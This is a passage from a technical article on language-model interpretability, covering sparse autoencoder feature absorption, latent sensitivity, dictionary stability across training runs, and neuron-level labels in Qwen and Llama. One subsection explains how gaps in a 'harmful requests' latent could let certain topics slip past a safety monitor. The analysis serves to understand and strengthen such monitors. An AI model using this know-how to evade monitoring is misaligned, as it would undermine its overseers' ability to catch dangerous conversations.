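The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents per token. Allowing more latents to be active raises the first-letter latents' sensitivity but lowers their precision, so it does not solve the problem.

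Two later papers report rates for Gemma 2 2B using a variation of this measure. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports 49% for a BatchTopK SAE with about 40 active latents per token. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports averages of 36% and 33% for SAEs on two layers, with a spread of about 20 percentage points around each.

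The original measure is conservative because it leaves out latents that fire too weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a second score that covers the weak firings. The original measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the word itself have little effect.

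But first letters may be an unusually bad case. Every word has one, and a large dictionary has separate latents for many common words, so absorption can happen in many places. A rate of 0.49 for first letters doesn't mean a typical latent misses half of the examples it should catch.

### Writing new examples for a latent

Most concepts have no simple rule for listing what fits them, and a label may be a poor substitute for one. The labels may partly explain the low sensitivity that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2's neurons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore left the label out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a latent, ten of them among its strongest activating examples, with the activating tokens marked. The model then wrote ten new passages that resembled the examples and varied in the same ways. For instance,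 if all the examples mention watermelons in different settings, the new passages should too. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Adding a label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues believe this is because automatic labels are sometimes too general.

They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 were suitable. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Among the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

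Chance can explain some of the 82 but hardly any of the 23. If a latent's true sensitivity is 0.8 and the ten passages are independent, the latent has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer of them and less than a 0.01% chance of firing on two or fewer.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written bad passages, so Tian and colleagues had people compare single passages with a latent's known examples, without telling them where each passage came from. All the latents had high interpretability scores.

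| Passage | Number rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New passage on which the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real example for the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Passage written for another latent | 16 | all "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

This is good evidence that most of the failed passages were fair tests, since raters called only one of the 62 unrelated. But the margin of error on the difference between 79% and 83% is about 18 percentage points, so the failed passages could be noticeably worse than real examples. Eight of the latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, this may have been because the new passages began with the text that was supposed to activate the latent, with no earlier context.

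When a latent doesn't fire on a passage, even a fair one, the passage alone doesn't show whether the latent misses part of its concept, as with "short", or the concept is narrower than either GPT-4.1-mini or the human raters noticed. EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for example, should not fire on "please stop". A careful reader would probably notice if all 15 examples contained one of these words, but other conditions are harder to see. Chanin and colleagues could tell which explanation applied to "short" because they had a probe and could measure the effect on the model's spelling. Tian and colleagues had neither a probe nor such a measurement. In both cases, someone who relied on the examples would expect the latent to fire when it doesn't.

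The test can also miss small gaps. If a latent doesn't activate on one topic that makes up 5% of its concept, there is about a 60% chance that ten passages chosen at random from that concept won't include the topic (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the latent would then get a perfect score.

### Sensitivity in larger dictionaries

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million, so the share of new passages that the latents missed roughly doubled. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fire. They also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

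These averages cover only latents that passed a filter. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and to still fire on at least 90% of those passages after they were cut to about 20 tokens. This removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the largest ones. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average, since one that depends on a long context would often fail on the shortened passages. The decline might therefore be steeper among all latents, but this experiment can't measure that, because short passages don't fairly test latents that need more context. The general trend held when Tian and colleagues made the filter stricter or looser.

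Absorption would explain such a decline, because a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can leave gaps in what the general ones catch. Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the failures absorption caused.

### A latent for harmful requests

A company might use a latent labelled "harmful requests" to flag dangerous conversations, and the latent's top examples could all be clearly harmful. If its sensitivity is 0.9, it will still miss 1,000 of every 10,000 harmful requests. If absorption causes the misses, they will be concentrated in topics that have their own latents, so someone who asks about one of those topics could escape detection every time.

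The same gaps can affect attempts to change a model, because setting the latent to zero would leave the absorbed part of the concept untouched. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a different first letter by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. This worked completely for some words and had no effect on others, although they did not trace the failures to absorption.

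In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs detect harmful intent in users' requests. A probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. The best single latent usually did much worse. Several latents together came close to the probe but were less reliable on new kinds of requests. This is strong evidence against relying on one latent, whatever its label. It is weaker evidence that the latents are faulty, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Smith and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, and also suggest that SAEs may learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them.

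### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested ones, the smallest with 2,048 latents. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

Loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ uses the first 6,144, and x̂₅ uses all of them. (We leave out a small extra term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.)

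In the two-latent example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short". If the S latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs s and misses only t, so the error is 1. If the S latent does not fire, the error is 2. The gap in the S latent therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it did not do before.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the intended effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

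On Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, but the SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also report better results on other tests, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found two of these so unreliable that an SAE's score could get worse as training progressed. That audit didn't cover the absorption measure, and a tenfold reduction is much larger than the differences between similar SAEs that Chanin found hard to detect.

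Nested dictionaries have not solved the wider problem of sensitivity. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as the SAEs grew. One likely reason is that nesting protects a general latent from absorption only if the specific latent is in a later group. In Bussmann's SAE, 53% of the latents are in the last group, where nothing in the loss prevents them from absorbing one another.

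*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several SAE designs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs identified the features best, but their average F1 score was at most about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the correct answers. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

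In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to improve nested dictionaries by training them repeatedly and keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents, and new SAEs built around it did better on several benchmarks. A core this small may be useful for tracking a few general concepts, but most of a 65,000-latent dictionary would still come from ordinary training.

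## Dictionaries trained twice: do the same features come back?

SAE training starts from random weights. If a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start has different latents, a label such as "starts with S" may describe one training run rather than the network. Intelligence testing had a similar problem, because many rotated sets of factors fit the same correlations. But correlations omit much of the information in the data, and some of that information can show which set of factors is right.

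### How sparsity can fix the axes

Suppose two hidden factors are independent and each follows a bell curve. If we plot each person as a point, with one factor on each axis, the points form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same however we turn the axes, so we can't tell from the data which pair of axes matches the original factors.

Suppose each factor is zero for most people and large for a few. Almost all the points away from the centre then lie along one axis or the other, and the cloud looks like a plus sign. An analyst who starts with the wrong axes will see a tilted plus sign and know how far to turn the axes. Maxwell proved in 1860 that, for independent factors, only the bell curve gives a cloud that looks the same from every angle.

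Rohe and Zeng (2020) use this theorem in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* to explain why varimax, the most popular rotation method, succeeds. For uncorrelated factors, varimax picks the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers of people's factor scores. A point at distance 1 along an axis contributes 1⁴ + 0⁴ = 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, its coordinates become (0.71, 0.71) and it contributes only 0.5. Varimax therefore turns the axes until they run along the arms of the plus sign.

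Rohe and Zeng prove that, with enough data, this recovers the original factors if they are independent and have heavier tails than a bell curve. Any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets the second condition. Thurstone's preference for simple structure therefore has a statistical justification. Zeros in the loadings are not always enough to recover the factors, though. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2022) gives the example of a factor that affects only one of three tests and so can't be distinguished from that test's own noise.

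Most SAE latents are inactive on far more than five sixths of tokens. But varimax can find at most one factor per dimension, and an SAE usually has many more latents than dimensions, so its dictionary has to meet further conditions to be unique.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Even a fixed dictionary may describe the same input in two ways. Suppose it contains the directions "blue" (1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "blue square" (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 1) could be described as "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, or as "blue square" alone at strength 1.41. An input cannot have two such descriptions if at most k latents can fire at once and no direction in any set of 2k is a weighted sum of the others in that set.

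According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), checking this condition is NP-hard, so researchers use simpler tests, such as ones based on the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. One sufficient test requires every similarity to be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For k = 64 this limit is 0.008, while random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Real dictionaries therefore fail this test, although their descriptions could still be unique.

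The data must also rule out other dictionaries. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem about two dictionaries of m latents that both meet the condition above. If both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² examples, they are the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With m = 16 latents and k = 3 active at a time, the set has 940,800 examples. With m = 16,384 and k = 64, it has about 10³⁶³. Fewer may be enough in practice. In the experiment with 16 latents, Song and colleagues used 50,000 examples, and the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones.

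SAEs for real models reconstruct activations imperfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) names three further obstacles to recovering the same features. Latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary often contains pairs of nearly opposite directions. Other directions may be too similar to tell apart when they occur together. The encoder may also be too simple to find the best combination of latents.

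Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same reconstruction accuracy but different activations. In practice, the directions can match much better than the activations. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active on a token in either run were active in both. Two latents with almost the same direction could therefore have different top examples and get different labels.

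Allowing negative activations raised this overlap to 63%. A version with a more powerful encoder reached 99.7% on artificial data but only 38% on Pythia.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

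When an SAE was trained twice, the two versions shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents found in more runs had better scores on average, but some latents that did not come back also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. By contrast, a latent for adverbs such as "often" came back with a similarity of 0.97.

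In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of an SAE's latents were stable, meaning they had a counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's.

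The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

Unlike label scores, stability clearly distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

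More training data helps only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million.

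### The case for measuring consistency

Song and colleagues think that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency, and that papers should routinely report it. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one and take the average size of the cosine similarity:

consistency = (1/m) × Σ |dᵢ · d′ᵢ|

Here dᵢ is a latent's direction in the first SAE, d′ᵢ is its partner's direction in the second, and all directions have length one. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of about 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of latents reappeared in the second SAE. Song and colleagues had tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent.

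Average similarity was much lower for rare latents than for common ones. The rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. A label for a rare concept, which may be the kind a safety researcher most wants, is therefore less likely to match a latent in the retrained dictionary.

Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the labels of paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with similar directions usually had similar labels. Pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, had an average rating of 8.3, while pairs below 0.2 had ratings of about 2.

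The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between training runs with the older design, which penalises the sum of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older design more consistent, with under 1% of its latents unstable, but it explained only 83 to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. The studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and settings, any of which could explain the disagreement.

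An SAE can represent the true features well even when its consistency between runs is low. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the consistency between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could match the same feature well, and the choice among them varied from run to run.

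### Latents that break down into smaller ones

Dictionary size can also change the labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the latent was probably duplicating information already there.

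Larger dictionaries contained new latents as well as narrower versions or combinations of latents from smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smallest.

Leask and colleagues studied the combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 original directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

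The parts clearly carry information about the whole, but four random alternatives make this a fairly easy test. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may be missing much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Even a perfect breakdown would not show that GPT-2 treats Einstein as a sum of these parts, because the network could still use the whole separately, for example to recall facts that are true only of Einstein.

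Leask and colleagues explain why training might favour latents that represent combinations of properties. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two for each object. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one per object. Both SAEs reconstruct the objects, and "blue", "square" and "blue square" could all be accurate labels for their latents.

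In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that one dictionary is the right one. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most K features from a fixed list, and that every set of K features occurs together at varied enough strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features active at a time, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

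The nine-latent dictionary uses one latent where the original uses two, which seems to contradict this, but the theorem assumes that the strengths of properties vary. A single direction can replace "blue" and "square" if they always occur together at equal strength, but if their strengths vary independently, it can't reconstruct both a strongly blue object that is only roughly square and a clearly square object that is only slightly blue. It is uncertain how often the strengths of properties inside language models vary in this way.

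Peng and colleagues also predicted that larger SAEs would keep the most common features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to a size of 131,072. Some general latents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs but came back in larger ones. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents, whereas principal components usually had no overlap and at most 15%.

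This is hard to explain if every dictionary divides the activations differently. But 70% of 4,000 is only 2,800 latents, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of that dictionary's labels could still depend on its size or seed. These models also don't predict the next token, so the result may not hold for models that do.

### When the most important latents are the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the few latents with the largest effects on a model were less reproducible than latents chosen at random, although we might expect them to be the most reproducible. They measured a latent's effect by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with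 about 27 of 50 random latents.

The cause is a few extremely large activations, which many language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, so an SAE had to reconstruct that direction well to keep its error low. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly they fire, so an SAE can reconstruct that direction equally well in many different ways.

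Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. To reconstruct 100v, an SAE could use one latent with direction v and activation 100. It could also use two latents, with directions 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, each with activation 83.3. Their sum is

83.3 × (0.6v + 0.8u) + 83.3 × (0.6v − 0.8u) = 100v

The parts along u cancel. Since any perpendicular u works, training with different seeds can produce different pairs. If we set one of the two latents to zero, the other leaves 66.7u uncancelled, which may badly disrupt the model. The zeroed latent then looks important, although u is unrelated to the signal being reconstructed.

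Two experiments support this explanation. Removing only the parts of the top 50 latents that were perpendicular to v caused 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models tested. The other experiment added a penalty on the sum of activations, which is 167 for the pair and 100 for the single latent. With the penalty, 95% of GPT-2's top 50 latents came back, compared with 6% without it.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that came back from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the SAEs reconstructed everything else more accurately. For an existing SAE, excluding latents partly aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well.

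Seven of the ten models had the problem. It was absent in both Gemma 2 models and in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounted for much less variance. The remedy did little to help ordinary latents, and only 44 to 68% of them came back.

However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. They had normalised the activations before training, which may explain the different result, since Delisle and Tan found that normalisation can greatly reduce the influence of the dominant direction.

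### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers could interpret the instability in at least three ways, which have different consequences for labels.

| Reading | If a label recurs | If a label does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| The network has fixed features, and SAEs find them badly | It probably names one of these features and should survive in larger dictionaries | It names a feature that other runs missed, or a mixture; better training should recover the feature or separate the mixture |
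| Several dictionaries are equally valid, like maps at different scales | The runs made similar choices; the label may disappear at another dictionary size | It may be just as accurate, with other latents covering the same information in the other run |
| Unstable latents are artefacts | It has passed one check for artefacts | It describes how one SAE solved its training problem; a better method should remove it at no cost |

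The first reading fits common latents best. Half of the latents in Gerasimov's SAEs came back almost every time, and many of Peng's survived a 32-fold increase in dictionary size. The first reading also explains why rare latents are less stable, since an SAE sees fewer examples of them. But the unstable share levelled off at 8% with more data, when it should have kept falling if poor training were the only problem.

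That remainder is easier to explain on the second reading. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but latents in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Different runs found the same plane but different axes within it, as with rotated factors. The comparison with map scales better fits Leask's results, which involve a choice between general and specific latents.

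The latents that Delisle and Tan traced to the dominant direction are clear artefacts, because removing their cause made the SAEs more accurate. But they make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they don't justify dismissing every unstable latent. The Supreme Court latent, for example, had a good label, and the training data of both SAEs included the citations. To find out what happened to it, we would have to check whether several latents in the second SAE together identify the same citations.

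All three readings can therefore be right about different parts of the same dictionary. Before treating a label as a fact about the network, a researcher should at least train a second SAE, preferably of a different size, and check that the matching latent fires on the same inputs. Even if it does, the label could be misleading, because two SAEs with the same training objective can make the same mistake. For example, the gap that absorption leaves at "short" lowers the loss whatever the seed, so it could well appear in every training run. A latent that fails the check may still be useful for finding those inputs with the SAE it came from.

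## The 2026 case for neurons in Qwen and Llama

Neurons are part of the model itself, so they avoid the problem of dictionaries that change from run to run. Two people studying the same model get the same neurons and activations without having to choose a seed or dictionary size. Most researchers moved to learned dictionaries anyway, because a neuron's strongest examples often looked unrelated. Anthropic (2022) reported that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models. In October and November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this view was too pessimistic.

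### Why neurons can't be rotated freely

These neurons are in a model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer reads the residual stream, computes thousands of activations for each token, and adds a weighted combination of them back to the stream.

We can rotate the axes of the residual stream without changing what the model does, as long as we also rotate the weights that read from it and write to it. Thurstone had the same freedom with his factors. We can't do this with MLP neurons, because the network applies a non-linear function to each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −1 before a ReLU, which outputs (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (1.41, −2.83), and the ReLU outputs (1.41, 0). In the original axes, this is (1, 1) instead of (3, 0), so a network with its neurons along the rotated axes would compute something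 different. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and BERT's neuron 221 did not lie on such an axis.

The neurons of Qwen and Llama are slightly more complicated. Each has activation

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. Here x is the list of numbers the neuron reads, g and u are its two lists of input weights, and w is its list of output weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g · x works as a gate. If g · x is 4, the gate is open, and the activation is 11.8 when u · x is 3 and −11.8 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size either way. A neuron can thus fire strongly in two directions, which Goodfire's researchers call its poles. One pole adds w to the stream and the other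 subtracts it. (Reversing the signs of both u and w changes nothing in the model, so it is arbitrary which pole counts as positive.)

Arora and colleagues found that the choice of axes greatly affects how many units are needed to preserve a behaviour. They looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that preserve its choice of verb, such as "are" after "The parents", when all other units are held at their average values. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of neurons. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost completely. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference in size.

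There are also theoretical reasons to expect less mixing in neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. If so, it could make sense to use dictionaries for the residual stream and labels for neurons in the same model.

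A privileged basis makes a network more likely to represent concepts along its neurons' axes, but it doesn't guarantee one concept per neuron. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components. The components explained the network more completely, and people found them easier to interpret. This is compatible with the 80% drop in matching concepts that Bau and colleagues found when they randomly rotated an AlexNet layer, because neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than principal components. The advantage of principal components may also be limited to the first few. In *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier comparison based on automatic labels, only about the first 30 of 2,048 components were highly interpretable,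 and the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. Learned features had better labels than both neurons and random directions in that comparison, so the case for neurons in 2026 has to rest on newer evidence.

### One main job for 90% of poles

Cammarata worked on the curve detectors and started OpenAI's project to label GPT-2's neurons, which found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. But in his October 2026 essay, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

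Much of the older evidence for mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, and Cammarata has re-examined it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, in which later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. He now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. If superposition happened only because a network ran out of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more mixtures. This is good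 evidence that the original's last layer was a poor guide to networks in general. Still, its neurons really were mostly uninterpretable, so anyone who read their top examples in 2019 and found no clear label had not made a mistake.

For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

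This kind of explanation is easy to overuse, because a resourceful reader can connect almost any two concepts, as Armstrong and Soelberg did with the traits of supervisors who didn't exist. It is more convincing when someone has watched the neuron during training, since the intermediate step has to appear at the right time. If nobody has examined the neuron's history, "related offshoot" is a guess, just as a label is.

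Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on what he counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether each neuron has one job depends on how weak an activation we include and how broad a concept we allow. Counting only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He advises treating any such score as a rough indication.

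The opposite error can also occur. The auditing tool reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in these cases the next word was often "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the text before the neuron fired.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may still differ. Labeling the poles separately is reasonable because they push the model in opposite directions, but it would be a misreading to say that 90% of neurons mean one thing.

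### Removing the weakest 92% of activations

The essay's estimate relies on judgements about what belongs together. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also measures how changing neurons affects the model. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

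For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. The rise is small for removing so many activations, but it isn't negligible. If doubling a model's size lowered its loss by 5%, for example, a 2.9% rise would cancel more than half of that improvement.

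This experiment directly tests whether weak activations matter, a question on which Bricken and colleagues could argue convincingly only for a one-layer model. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations at once, so the test also captures any large effect they have together. The result is strong evidence that this model depends mostly on its strongest activations. But the loss is an average, so weak activations could still be essential on some rare kind of text.

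But "strong" here covers far more than the usual top examples. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a sample of a million tokens, these two ranges contain 60,000 of a neuron's activations, so a label based on the top twenty passages still has to be tested on the rest.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause each strong firing and which later neurons use it, then grouped firings with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect on the model. This tracing is much better evidence than similar-looking passages, because it would expose the invented unit whose top twenty examples all came from a minority meaning. Some neurons have several modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for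 "tornado". The two words have the same ending, so whether this is a second function or an offshoot of the first again depends on what we count as a separate function.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a label for each neuron after running experiments on it, and tested the labels in three ways.

| What a model did with the label | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
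| Simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Wrote texts intended to activate the neuron | Stronger firings than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first result is the least informative. Like detection, a test against random text hardly penalises a label that is too broad, such as "US states" for the Colorado neuron. It is also a poor measure of false alarms in ordinary text, where firings are much rarer.

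The simulation is a more demanding test because it measures whether the label's errors affect the model's predictions. Removing a neuron makes those predictions worse, and even the best replacement in the tested range may not undo all of the damage. Activations predicted from the label undid 73% as much damage as the best replacement. The test resembles OpenAI's ablation score for GPT-2, but it applies only where the neuron fires strongly, so it doesn't measure how well the labels describe weaker firings.

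The third test, like the clarity score, can expose a label that is too broad. Texts that set a new record are evidence that the label includes something that activates the neuron. The label may still omit other things that activate it, and the most extreme text may be unlike anything the model normally reads.

These results are good evidence that strong firings in this model serve few functions and that short labels can describe them. They are weaker evidence that the usual labelling routine works, because the agents could run experiments to check a first guess, which a labeller given only ten passages cannot do.

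### A neuron that adds "John"

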